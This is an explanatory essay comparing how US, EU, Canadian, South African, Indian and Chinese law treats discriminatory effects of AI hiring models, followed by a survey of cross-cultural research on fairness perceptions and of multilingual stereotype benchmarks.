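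Lawyers often contrast two ideas of equality. Formal equality means treating like cases alike, and an employer can satisfy it by applying the same cutoff to everyone. Substantive equality means correcting for unequal starting positions, so if fewer women reach the cutoff, the reason also matters. Most legal systems contain some of each.

### Does intent matter?

US lawyers distinguish disparate treatment, which is treating a person worse because of a protected characteristic, from disparate impact, which is using a neutral-looking rule that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. An applicant who alleges disparate treatment generally has to prove intent. The employer in the example would probably win a disparate treatment case.

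Disparate impact goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 US Supreme Court decision. Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, had kept Black workers in its lowest-paid department. It then required a high school diploma and passing scores on two general aptitude tests for better jobs. At the 1960 census, 34% of the state's white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of its Black men. Employees who had joined without a diploma were already doing those better jobs well. The lower courts had found no discriminatory purpose behind the requirements, but the Supreme Court ruled against Duke Power because the company had not shown that the requirements were related to job performance.

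Congress added the doctrine to Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, in 1991, as Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability* recounts. A case now has up to three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
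3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by identifying a less harmful alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

EU law has a similar pair of concepts, direct and indirect discrimination, but even direct discrimination does not require wrongful intent. In *Dekker* (1990), the EU's Court of Justice held an employer liable, regardless of fault, for refusing to hire a woman because she was pregnant. In *CHEZ* (2015), an electricity company had put its meters six or seven metres up, too high to read, in a mainly Roma district of a Bulgarian town, but at eye level elsewhere. The Court held that this could be direct discrimination if the company had acted for reasons related to ethnicity, and could otherwise be indirect discrimination.

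In *City Council of Pretoria v Walker* (1998), South Africa's Constitutional Court considered a council that charged white suburbs for metered electricity and water but charged Black townships a flat rate, and sued only suburban residents for non-payment. The court treated this as indirect race discrimination because the districts matched race so closely, and held that the complainant did not have to prove intent. It accepted the flat rate as fair while the council was still installing meters, but found the selective lawsuits unfair.

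Canada calls the concept adverse-effects discrimination. In *Fraser v. Canada* (2020), three retired policewomen had temporarily shared jobs to look after their children. The pension rules let officers who were suspended or on unpaid leave buy back full pension credits, but job-sharers could not. All the job-sharers between 2010 and 2014 were women. The Supreme Court found sex discrimination, although the rules did not mention sex and the women had chosen to share their jobs. India's Supreme Court drew on *Fraser* a year later in *Nitisha v. Union of India*. It ruled for women army officers who had to meet a medical standard in middle age that their male colleagues had met at a much younger age.

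Chinese law is less clear about unintended effects. The Labour Law bans employment discrimination by ethnicity, race, sex and religious belief. The Employment Promotion Law adds "etc." to the same list and separately protects disabled people, carriers of infectious diseases and rural workers, but neither statute defines indirect discrimination. In the best-known case, a hotel in Zhejiang rejected Yan Jialin's job application and gave "Henan person" as its reason. In 2019 the Hangzhou Internet Court held that a person's home region could also be an unlawful ground and awarded her 10,000 yuan. Without such a stated reason, a woman whose only evidence was the ratio of 0.64 would find discrimination much harder to prove.

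### The American retreat from disparate impact

President Trump's April 2025 executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025), aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". Under the order, federal agencies must give low priority to enforcing any law to the extent that it includes such liability, and must review their pending cases. The attorney general must examine whether federal law overrides state rules that impose such liability.

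The order rests on formal equality, describing the national principle as "equality of opportunity, not equal outcomes." According to the order, the disparate impact doctrine creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination and pushes employers into racial balancing because they fear lawsuits over any gap in outcomes.

That description is hard to reconcile with Title VII's second step, which lets an employer keep a test that measures what the job requires. Potomac Law's *Disparate Impact Under Fire* likewise explains that liability does not depend on conscious intent, but that business necessity is a defence. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, argues that not requiring intent makes the doctrine especially useful for AI, which can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot explain. Burrows formerly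 chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII.

The order's point about incentives is stronger, since an employer that wants to avoid a lawsuit may well start adjusting results by race, which US law also restricts. The Justice Department has since issued an opinion that treats selection procedures as "presumptively job-related", which would relieve employers of much of the second step. Former agency leaders reply that the Supreme Court has long treated the two parts of Title VII as compatible, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*. They also object that the department relies on a separate opinion by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined.

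An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so applicants can still sue, but they lose the government's help. *Trump's Executive Order*, from the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, points out that the order also pushes agencies to ask courts to lift settlements and injunctions the agencies won on this basis.

### Mobley v. Workday

Much of this is still unsettled, as the leading private lawsuit over hiring software shows. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many large employers use to screen applicants. The plaintiffs allege that the software discriminates against Black people, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities.

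Workday does not employ the people its customers reject, so the court first had to decide whether discrimination law applied to it. The court rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that the company recruited candidates. But as Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains, the court accepted that Workday could be its customers' "agent", because they had plausibly delegated the job of rejecting and advancing candidates to it. A software company can therefore face a claim even though its customers make the final hiring decisions.

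The EEOC supported Mobley at this stage and cited algorithm guidance that it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. In May 2025 the court let Mobley notify other older applicants nationwide so they could join the age claim. Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts have taken that view, while the district court hearing the case took the opposite view in 2017.

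On 22 June 2026, Judge Rita Lin allowed two more claims against Workday to proceed, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). One is that California's discrimination law covers the company's conduct at its headquarters in the state, even when the applicants and jobs are elsewhere. The other is that Workday's software screens out disabled people through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in their employment history.

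Workday denies the allegations, saying that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits" and that it tests its products for harm to protected groups. The first point addresses a claim of disparate treatment but not one of disparate impact, to which the testing is more relevant. These rulings decide which claims may go forward, not whether Workday's software discriminated.

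### State laws, and Colorado's change of course

Some states and cities have their own rules. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating, and from using postcodes as a proxy for protected characteristics. New York City requires employers to have automated hiring tools independently audited every year and to publish the selection rates. An employer there would have to publish the ratio of 0.64, but the city's rule sets no minimum ratio.

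Colorado's AI Act of 2024, SB 24-205, went furthest, but the state later retreated from it. The Act defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of a protected characteristic, such as age, disability, race, sex or limited proficiency in English. It would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent such discrimination. The definition exempted the use of AI to widen an applicant pool in order to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

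Elon Musk's company xAI challenged Colorado's AI law in April 2026, and the Justice Department (2026) asked to join the lawsuit. The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, both by requiring companies to prevent unintended disparities and by exempting measures for diversity. Its complaint, quoted in Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*, contends that companies could comply only if they "expressly use demographic characteristics" when building and using their models. A company does need demographic data to measure a disparity, but it can often reduce the disparity without them, for instance by dropping a feature that does not predict performance.

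The court never had to test the 2024 law in operation, because on 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. The new act does not define algorithmic discrimination. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the privacy group EPIC, lists what else the legislature dropped, including the duty of care, risk management programmes and impact assessments. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted that xAI's pending challenge might still delay the start date. By late November the date had not changed, and Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) advised companies to prepare for it.

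Most of the new duties concern information. The employer in the example would have to tell applicants that it uses the model. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, it would have to explain the model's role and how to ask for a review by someone with the authority to change the decision. The reviewer must not "default to the system output". The employer would have to offer the review only as far as is commercially reasonable.

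The act refers to existing state law for discrimination itself. Courts must divide fault between the developer and the deployer, and the developer is liable only if the deployer used the product as intended or advertised. Contracts that shift this liability between them are void. Following the act's disclosure rules is no defence to a discrimination claim, but a rejected woman in Colorado would still have to show that the gap broke existing state law.

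Only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure duties. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) reports that the attorney general's office plans to focus first on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw, who writes for the US Chamber of Commerce, wants that plan written into the rules. The old law has remained a political target since its repeal, and a federal proposal singled it out in July, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026).

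### How large does the gap have to be?

Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978, US agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The women in the example have a ratio of 0.64, so the employer would have to select 40 of them instead of 32 to reach the 0.8 threshold.

The four-fifths rule does not settle whether the employer broke the law. A gap below the line can still have a justification, and under the guidelines a smaller gap can also count if it is statistically and practically significant. A ratio takes no account of how many people applied:

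| Men selected | Women selected | Ratio | Below four-fifths? | Could it easily be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.60 | Yes | Yes |
| 50 of 100 | 32 of 100 | 0.64 | Yes | No, about 1 in 100 |
| 500 of 1,000 | 450 of 1,000 | 0.90 | No | No, about 1 in 40 |

The EEOC plans to rescind the parts of the guidelines that are its own interpretation. The National Law Review reports that the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. It also reports that other agencies could keep applying the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* adds that the proposal went to the White House for review. Disparate impact would remain part of Title VII after rescission, but employers would lose a familiar explanation of how to show that a test is job-related.

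EU law has no equivalent number. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the Court of Justice considered a British rule that protected employees from unfair dismissal only after two years in the job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the condition, a ratio of 0.89. The Court said the difference did not appear considerable, but added that a smaller gap could be enough if it persisted over a long period. In *Fraser*, Canada's Supreme Court also declined to set a universal threshold. It allowed claimants to rely on statistics, evidence about a group's situation, or both.

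### What justifies a gap?

The employer's best argument is that the model selects qualified men and women at the same rate, and that it selects fewer women overall because the employer's records show fewer qualified women. Whether this argument succeeds depends on what the employer has to prove.

In the United States, the employer would have to show that the scores predict job performance. If the labels are supervisors' ratings, a woman challenging the model could argue that the ratings are biased. She could also propose another model that finds good workers with a smaller gap between men and women.

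Under EU law, an indirectly discriminatory practice must pass a proportionality test. It needs a legitimate aim, and the means must be "appropriate and necessary". Finding competent staff is a legitimate aim, and a model that predicts competence is an appropriate means. Necessity is harder to show, because a structured interview might work as well and exclude fewer women. Once an applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove there was none. The law allows direct discrimination only in narrow cases, such as a genuine occupational requirement, but accepts wider justifications for direct discrimination based on age.

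Canadian employers must also consider changing the requirement or making exceptions to it. Tawney Meiorin had fought forest fires in British Columbia for three years when the government introduced a fitness test that included running 2.5 kilometres in 11 minutes. She took 49 seconds too long and lost her job. About 35% of women passed at the first attempt, roughly half the rate for men (65% to 70%). The Supreme Court ruled for her in 1999 because the government had not shown that firefighters needed that level of aerobic fitness to work safely. An employer must show that it adopted a standard in good faith and for a purpose connected with the job, and that it could not accommodate the people the standard excludes without undue hardship.

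South Africa's constitution prohibits "unfair discrimination", which implies that some discrimination is fair. Discrimination on a listed ground such as sex or race is presumed unfair unless the other side proves it fair. Under *Harksen v Lane* (1997), judges look at the complainant's position in society, the measure's purpose, and how seriously it affects the person's rights and dignity. In *President v Hugo*, decided the same year, an imprisoned father objected that Nelson Mandela had released mothers of young children but not fathers. The Constitutional Court accepted that this was sex discrimination but considered it fair, mainly because mothers did most of the childcare.

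South Africa's Employment Equity Act allows employers to use psychological and similar assessments only if research has shown them to be valid and reliable, they can be applied fairly to everyone, and they are not biased against any group. A hiring model that scores aptitude or personality could well fall under this rule. The employer would then need evidence about the model before using it, whereas a US employer may not have to produce any until somebody sues.

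### Can software apply the test?

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021) that EU discrimination law is hard to turn into code. Judges decide case by case which groups to compare, which applicants belong in the comparison, how large a gap is too large and whether a justification is good enough. They often rely on common sense instead of statistics. Wachter and colleagues see this flexibility as a strength because the law can adapt to new circumstances, but it gives developers no fixed threshold to use.

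They do not conclude that measurement is pointless. They propose that companies routinely calculate conditional demographic disparity, which compares a group's share of the rejected with its share of the selected, first overall and then among people who are alike in some relevant respect. For the hiring model:

| | Women's share of the selected | Women's share of the rejected |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 32 of 82 = 39% | 68 of 118 = 58% |
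| Qualified applicants | 16 of 56 = 29% | 4 of 14 = 29% |
| Unqualified applicants | 16 of 26 = 62% | 64 of 104 = 62% |

Overall, women are over-represented among those rejected, but the disparity disappears among people with the same qualifications. A judge would then have to decide whether "qualified" is a legitimate basis for comparison, which depends on how the employer arrived at its records.

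A fixed number can arguably be used alongside judgement. The four-fifths rule has coexisted with case-by-case justification for decades, and it at least helps employers decide when to investigate. But an employer can tune its model to a ratio of 0.81 and stop there, even if a better one is available.

Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth argue in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023) that some algorithmic bias could count as direct discrimination. Lawyers tend to assume it is indirect discrimination, which a company can justify. But if a model marks down graduates of women's colleges, a court might treat this as direct discrimination because the feature is so closely tied to sex. The company then normally couldn't defend the practice by showing that it was proportionate or that the model's predictions were accurate. A company therefore needs to know which features produced a gap between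 groups, as well as how large the gap is.

### May an employer treat groups differently to repair inequality?

In the United States, the employer could not legally close the gap by lowering the cutoff for women. Title VII forbids employers to adjust scores or use different cutoffs on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

An employer can also be liable for discarding a test. The city of New Haven threw out the results of promotion exams for firefighters because white candidates had done much better. On the exam for captains, 16 of 25 white candidates passed, compared with 3 of 8 Black and 3 of 8 Hispanic candidates, so each minority group's pass rate was 0.59 times the white rate. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that the city had discriminated against those who had passed. The city could discard the results because of race only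 if it had a strong basis in evidence to believe that keeping them would make it liable for disparate impact. The low ratio was not enough, because the exams appeared to be job-related.

Older Supreme Court judgments allow some voluntary plans to correct a marked imbalance in a workforce. Title VII itself is unchanged, but the EEOC has rescinded its guidance on such plans. The commission voted to do so on 29 June 2026, and the change took effect a week later, according to the National Law Review's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidance for Employers* (2026).

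EU law permits positive action within limits. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court of Justice rejected a rule in Bremen that automatically preferred a woman over an equally qualified man where women were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule because the employer could still choose the man for reasons specific to him. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that preferred women who were less qualified than male candidates. Software that added five points to every woman's score would probably be unlawful, while a tie-break that a person applied after looking at both candidates could be lawful.

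Canada and South Africa start from substantive equality. Section 15(2) of Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects government programmes that aim to improve the conditions of disadvantaged groups, and human rights laws contain similar provisions for private employers. South Africa's constitution describes such measures as part of achieving equality. Its Employment Equity Act requires larger employers to take these measures for Black people, women and people with disabilities. Employers may use preferential treatment and numerical goals, but not quotas, and the people they prefer must be suitably qualified.

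South African law can differ greatly from EU law in practice. Renate Barnard, a white police captain, twice got the highest interview score for a promotion. The national commissioner left the post empty because appointing her would not have improved the racial balance at that level, and the Constitutional Court upheld his decision in 2014.

India reserves fixed shares of public posts for disadvantaged groups. Its constitution allows the state to do this for "backward" classes that are under-represented, including the Scheduled Castes, who were historically treated as untouchable, and the Scheduled Tribes. In national recruitment by open competition, 15% of posts are reserved for Scheduled Castes, 7.5% for Scheduled Tribes, 27% for other backward classes and 10% for poorer people outside these groups. In *State of Kerala v. N.M. Thomas* (1976), most of the judges treated reservations as a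 way of achieving equality, not an exception to it.

An Indian government recruiter filling 200 posts would set aside 30 for Scheduled Castes and 15 for Scheduled Tribes, and rank each category separately with its own cutoff, often lower than the general one. Candidates from these groups who reach the general cutoff normally count towards the unreserved posts instead, so the reserved share is a minimum. A hiring model with a single cutoff for everyone could leave reserved posts unfilled and break the recruitment rules, although it is the safe choice for a US employer.

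These duties apply to the state. India has no general statute against caste discrimination in private hiring, so if a private company's model selected Scheduled Caste applicants at 0.64 times the usual rate, those applicants would have little legal recourse.

China also combines a ban on discrimination with preferences for certain groups. Its Employment Promotion Law requires employers to give "appropriate" consideration to ethnic minorities, and under national regulations at least 1.5% of an employer's staff should be disabled people. Employers below that share pay into a fund.

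### Why the same ratio can be lawful or unlawful

The table applies these rules to the ratio of 0.64. For India it assumes a public employer and a gap between castes.

| | What the employer must show | Can it lower the cutoff for the disadvantaged group? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Job-relatedness and business necessity | No |
| European Union | A legitimate aim and proportionate means | Not automatically |
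| Canada | A necessary standard, and no way to accommodate without undue hardship | Possibly, in a programme for a disadvantaged group |
| South Africa | That the discrimination is fair and the test valid and unbiased | Yes, for suitably qualified people |
| India | A good reason for a rule with unequal effects | Yes, where reservations apply |
| China | A genuine job requirement, if a court accepts the claim at all | For some groups |

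The ratio doesn't include any of the facts in the middle column. Two employers in the same country can have the same ratio, but one may win a discrimination case because it can show that its test predicts performance, while the other has never checked.

In some legal traditions, it also matters which group is selected less often. Suppose the model selected 50% of women and 32% of men. A US court would apply the same rules as if the rates were reversed. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) that members of a majority group do not face a higher burden of proof. In Canada, a man relying on the Charter would have to show that the gap reinforced or worsened a disadvantage, and in South Africa a court would consider whether men had suffered from past discrimination. Every statistical measure based on the size of a gap would give the same result whichever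 group was selected less often.

### Unfair prices without a protected group

All these rules depend on comparing groups of people. China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, also protects individual customers, whatever group they belong to. Under Article 24, companies that use personal data for automated decisions must make the process transparent and the results fair. They may not impose "unreasonable differential treatment" on individuals in prices or other terms of a transaction.

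Article 24 is aimed at a practice that Chinese consumers call "killing regulars with big data", in which a platform charges loyal customers more because it predicts they will not compare prices. Suppose two men of the same age, ethnicity and income book the same room at the same moment, and one pays 300 yuan while the other, a regular customer, pays 360. No protected characteristic is involved, so an audit by sex or ethnicity would find no disparity, but the regular customer may have a complaint under Article 24.

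In 2021, shortly before the law took effect, a court in Shaoxing ordered the travel company Ctrip to compensate a high-tier member who had paid 2,889 yuan for a room that the hotel sold for about 1,378. The court relied on consumer law and treated the case as fraud. Since July 2024, national consumer regulations have also banned charging different prices for the same product under the same conditions without the customer's knowledge.

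The word "unreasonable" allows some price differences, such as a discount for new customers. US discrimination law would normally allow the 60-yuan surcharge too, because being a loyal customer is not a protected characteristic. Colorado's new act comes closer to restricting such pricing, since it can treat worse prices as an "adverse outcome" when they seriously limit access to housing, credit or another covered service. Even then, the company has to give notice and an explanation but does not have to offer the lower price.

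Article 24 also applies to hiring. If an automated decision has a major effect on someone's rights and interests, that person can demand an explanation and refuse a decision made by automation alone. A woman the model rejected could use these rights without showing that it rejected women more often than men.

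## Cultural differences in what people judge fair

People's ideas of what is fair may differ from their country's laws. NIST states that perceptions of fairness differ among cultures, and researchers have found at least three kinds of difference. People disagree about which principle should decide who gets what, such as equality, merit, need or status. Different groups face discrimination in different countries, for example because of caste in India. People also trust different procedures for making decisions and correcting mistakes. A company that takes a hiring model abroad may therefore need a new fairness measure, new groups in its audit or a new way for applicants to complain.

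### How children divide a reward

*Fair Is Not Fair Everywhere* (Schäfer, Haun and Tomasello, 2015) compared 155 children aged 4 to 11 from three communities. One was a German suburb. Another was the ǂAkhoe Haiǁom of Namibia, a traditionally foraging people who value equality and discourage the accumulation of wealth. The third was the Samburu of Kenya, a herding people whose elders make most decisions about resources.

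The children fished for magnetic cubes in pairs. The researchers had rigged the game so that one child caught nine cubes and the other three. They gave each pair 12 treats, one per cube, and left the children alone to divide them.

| | Median share of the child with nine cubes | Pairs in which that child got more than half |
|---|---|---|
| German | 9 of 12 | 63% |
| Haiǁom | 7 of 12 | 68% |
| Samburu | 5.5 of 12 | 46% |

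German children typically divided the treats in proportion to the catch, while Haiǁom children gave the more successful child a small bonus. Samburu children often shared very unequally, but did not favour the child who had caught more. In a control round, an adult caught all the cubes and assigned nine to one child and three to the other. The median split was then even in all three communities, so the German children had been rewarding the catch and not just copying the numbers.

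The Samburu result is hard to interpret. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that these children may have had little practice at dividing things, because elders usually do this. They also think some principles are probably universal, because they find it difficult to imagine a culture that rewards laziness over hard work.

*A focus on fairness* (2015) describes another experiment, in which children in all the countries studied turned down divisions of sweets that were unfair to themselves. Only children in the United States, Canada and Uganda also turned down divisions that were unfair to the other child, so the difference was not simply between the West and everywhere else.

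### Luck and merit in 60 countries

For *Fairness Across the World* (2026), the economists Almås, Cappelen, Sørensen and Tungodden studied more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. Participants decided, as outsiders, whether to redistribute real money between two other people, as Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* explains. The economists distinguish three views of fairness:

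- Meritocrats accept inequality that comes from performance but not from luck.
- Egalitarians accept neither.
- Libertarians accept both.

The meritocratic view was most common in the West, but the other two had substantial support in many countries. People disagreed mainly over whether inequality caused by luck is fair. Science Norway reports that Norway and China were at opposite ends of the range.

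The same disagreement could arise over a hiring model that gives low scores to people who went to bad schools. A libertarian might accept the scores and an egalitarian might object. A meritocrat would first have to decide whether the scores reflect performance or bad luck.

### Which fairness measure do people choose?

For *Public Perceptions of Fairness Metrics Across Borders* (2024, results updated in May 2025), Sasaki, Tokuno and colleagues surveyed 1,000 people each in China, France, Japan and the United States. Participants chose the best fairness measure for hiring, an art prize and an employee award. The options included demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds and "quantitative parity", which requires selecting equal numbers from each group, however many people apply.

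Suppose 80 men and 20 women apply for 10 jobs, and 45 of the men and 5 of the women are qualified. If the employer hires only qualified people, the measures lead to different results:

| Measure | Men hired | Women hired | What is equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative parity | 5 | 5 | Number hired |
| Demographic parity | 8 | 2 | 10% of applicants |
| Equal opportunity | 9 | 1 | 20% of qualified applicants |

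Equalized odds would give the same result as equal opportunity here, because the employer hires nobody who is unqualified.

Participants' country influenced their choice more than any other characteristic. Many people in all four countries chose equal opportunity, but French participants were more likely than the others to choose quantitative parity. Japanese and American participants gave similar answers, although the researchers had expected Japan to resemble China. Men's and women's answers about hiring did not differ significantly.

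Confusion may partly explain the French result. The researchers analysed only the 1,532 people who answered at least five of eight test questions correctly, and the pass rate ranged from 51% in China to 24% in France. People with low test scores chose quantitative parity more often, perhaps by guessing, and some of those who passed may still have misunderstood the options. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that French universalism, the idea that all citizens are equal members of the state, may explain the preference, but they did not test this.

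### The Moral Machine and its critics

*The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), the best-known cross-cultural study of machine ethics, analysed 39.6 million decisions from an online game about self-driving cars, with players in 233 countries and territories. In the game, a car's brakes fail and the player chooses which of two groups will die. The groups differ in number, age, sex, social status and other features.

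Worldwide, players preferred to save humans over pets, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The researchers sorted 130 countries into three clusters by their players' choices. The preference for the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan and Indonesia, and stronger in the Southern cluster, which is mostly Latin American. Players in countries with more economic inequality were more inclined to save people of high status (a correlation of 0.41, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

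The players chose to take part, so they are not a representative sample of their countries. The dilemmas are also artificial, as Awad and colleagues acknowledge, because a real car cannot determine with certainty who is in the road or who will die.

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected instead that players could not say that a car should ignore such differences. They surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. Among those who had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% chose women. But when another group could also choose to treat men and women equally, 97.9% did so.

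*Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* points out that the first two options mentioned killing and the "equal" option did not. It also reports the preferences that 585,531 players stated using sliders, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Players still clearly favoured the young. On social status, the most common answer was equal treatment, although players' choices in the game had favoured people of high status. The link between inequality and status may therefore reflect a bias that many people would reject if asked directly, which would make it poor evidence of what they consider fair.

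It is unclear whether people outside the West want equal treatment as much as Bigman and Gray's participants did. Paulo and colleagues argue that "equal" can also mean different things. A car could treat a child and an old man equally by choosing between them at random or by staying in its lane.

### Disagreement within a country

National averages can hide a lot of disagreement. In Sasaki and colleagues' survey, no fairness measure received a majority in any country. Among pairs of German children in which one child had caught three times as many cubes as the other, a third split the treats evenly. Only 18% of Haiǁom pairs did so, although their divisions were more equal on average.

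Ideas of fairness vary with income. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022) report in *Attitudes to inequality* that people in richer countries hold more meritocratic views, as do richer people within a country. An employer's managers and its lowest-paid applicants may therefore have different ideas of fairness even if they grew up in the same city.

An invented example shows how a national difference can be real but tell a company little about individuals. Suppose people choose among four fairness measures:

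| | Measure 1 | Measure 2 | Measure 3 | Measure 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Country B | 30% | 40% | 20% | 10% |

The most popular fairness measure differs between the countries, and a large survey would easily detect this. But two people picked at random disagree 70% of the time if they are from the same country and 71% of the time if they are from different countries. A company that adopted each country's most popular measure would still be using one that most people there had not chosen.

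### Data, groups and recourse in India

The groups an audit should compare also vary between countries. *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021) argues that standard methods for making AI fair assume reliable data, familiar groups and a working system for complaints, and that India often lacks all three. Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues, who worked at Google, interviewed 36 researchers, activists, lawyers and other experts, each with 10 to 30 years' experience in social justice or with marginalised communities, and examined Indian AI projects, policies and news reports.

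Most fairness research they reviewed looked at race and gender. For India, they list caste, religion, class, ethnicity, disability, gender and sexual orientation as grounds for unfair treatment. Proxy variables work differently there too:

| Feature | What it may reveal in India | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Surname | Caste, religion, ethnicity | No large public dataset of Indian names for testing models |
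| Postcode | Caste, religion, class | Slums and expensive homes often share one |
| Spending on beef or pork | Religion, caste | Looks like an ordinary shopping record |
| Owning a motorbike | Wealth | A sign of wealth in a village, but a nuisance in Mumbai |

The data may also leave people out or describe the wrong person. At the time of the study, half the population had no internet access. Women often borrowed phones, and male heads of household sometimes answered surveys on their behalf. One interviewee had found that women took out loans in the names of male relatives to avoid bias in credit scoring.

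Suppose a lender's records show 100 loans to men and 20 to women, but women took out 30 of the loans recorded as men's. Women then have 50 of the 120 loans, and many of their repayments improve men's records. An auditor who used these records to compare the two groups would get the wrong repayment rates.

Adapting a model can introduce new problems. Police in eight Indian states used a face recognition service whose developers had retrained a Western model on photos of Indian film stars. Most of these stars have fair skin, so they were a poor sample of the population.

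When something goes wrong, people may have nowhere to complain. One interviewee described a blind passenger who wanted to pay electronically for a ride, but the driver insisted on cash and left. The passenger had no way to report it. Others said AI systems were replacing local officials who had helped people fix problems with their welfare payments. In the United States, research and press coverage had led to bans on some uses of face recognition, but interviewees said Indian journalists rarely asked technology companies hard questions.

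Sambasivan and colleagues conclude that adjusting a model's outputs could be "window dressing". They want affected communities to help define the problem, and they suggest that developers learn from Indian ideas of justice such as reservations. The interviews are good evidence that these problems exist, but not of how common they are. The researchers interviewed experts rather than the people most affected, and did so in English. Internet access has also grown since then. The researchers say that some of their concerns may apply to other countries.

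### Trust in people and machines

Trust in a procedure is weak evidence that it is fair. In a 2019 international survey that Sambasivan and colleagues cite, Indians were the most likely to call AI exciting and mostly good for society. People the researchers interviewed worried that such enthusiasm led officials to adopt inaccurate systems too early.

Answers about trust also depend on what people were just thinking about. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* describes an experiment with more than 11,000 people in eight European countries. Those who first considered discrimination by AI became more critical of human recruiters, and those who first considered discrimination by human recruiters became less worried about AI. A difference between two national surveys could therefore come from question order rather than culture.

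### Taking bias tests across borders

Developers often use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, to check language models for stereotypes. One of the most widely used is BBQ, which researchers in the United States published in 2022. A typical question describes two people and asks which of them did something that fits a stereotype. In some versions the text gives the answer, while in others it does not and the model should say that it cannot tell. The basic score is

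bias = 2 × (answers that fit the stereotype ÷ answers that pick a person) − 1

A model that always follows the stereotype scores 1, and one that follows it half the time scores 0.

*KoBBQ* (2023) adapted the BBQ bias test for South Korea. The researchers kept the questions that worked there, changed the social group named in others and removed those with no Korean equivalent. They also added categories such as region of origin and educational background, and surveyed Koreans to check which stereotypes were familiar. Models scored differently on KoBBQ than on a machine translation of BBQ. A good score on the translated test would not show whether a model was prejudiced against people from a particular Korean province, because that test has no questions about them.

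A low bias score can also come from poor language skills. A model that does not understand Korean and picks people at random will follow the stereotype about half the time and score about 0, as an unbiased model would. *Lost in Translation* (2026) states in its subtitle that lower bias scores "don't mean fairer models".

SHADES, a 2025 dataset, covers 304 stereotypes in 16 languages and includes people's notes on whether each is recognised in their region. But grammar makes comparisons difficult. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) required sentences in which one group could be replaced with another without changing anything else. This does not work for "Working women can't be good mothers", because "mothers" would have to change too. Only 194 of the English sentences and 158 of the Chinese ones were suitable.

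Researchers have also built bias tests from local material. IndiBias, an Indian benchmark in English and Hindi, covers caste. *From Language to Country to Valence* (2026) collected 12,000 items from Reddit posts in English, Spanish, French and German instead of translating English examples. But the dataset's categories are gender, race and religion, so it would miss many stereotypes about caste or home region.

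*StereoTales* (2026) tested 23 models, including leading commercial ones, by having them write stories in ten languages. All 247 people who rated the results were in the UK, so they may have missed insults that a local reader would notice. According to *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), studies of this kind show that models' use of stereotypes varies between languages with no single pattern. A company therefore can't assume from a model's results in English that it will do as well, or worse, in Hindi.

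### Does disagreement mean that no answer is better?

Cultural disagreement does not prove that every view of fairness is equally good. People once disagreed about what causes cholera, and some of them were wrong. Relativists, who hold that a decision is fair only by the standards of a particular society, can reply that scientists could settle the cholera question with evidence, whereas no experiment can show whether merit or equality is the right principle.

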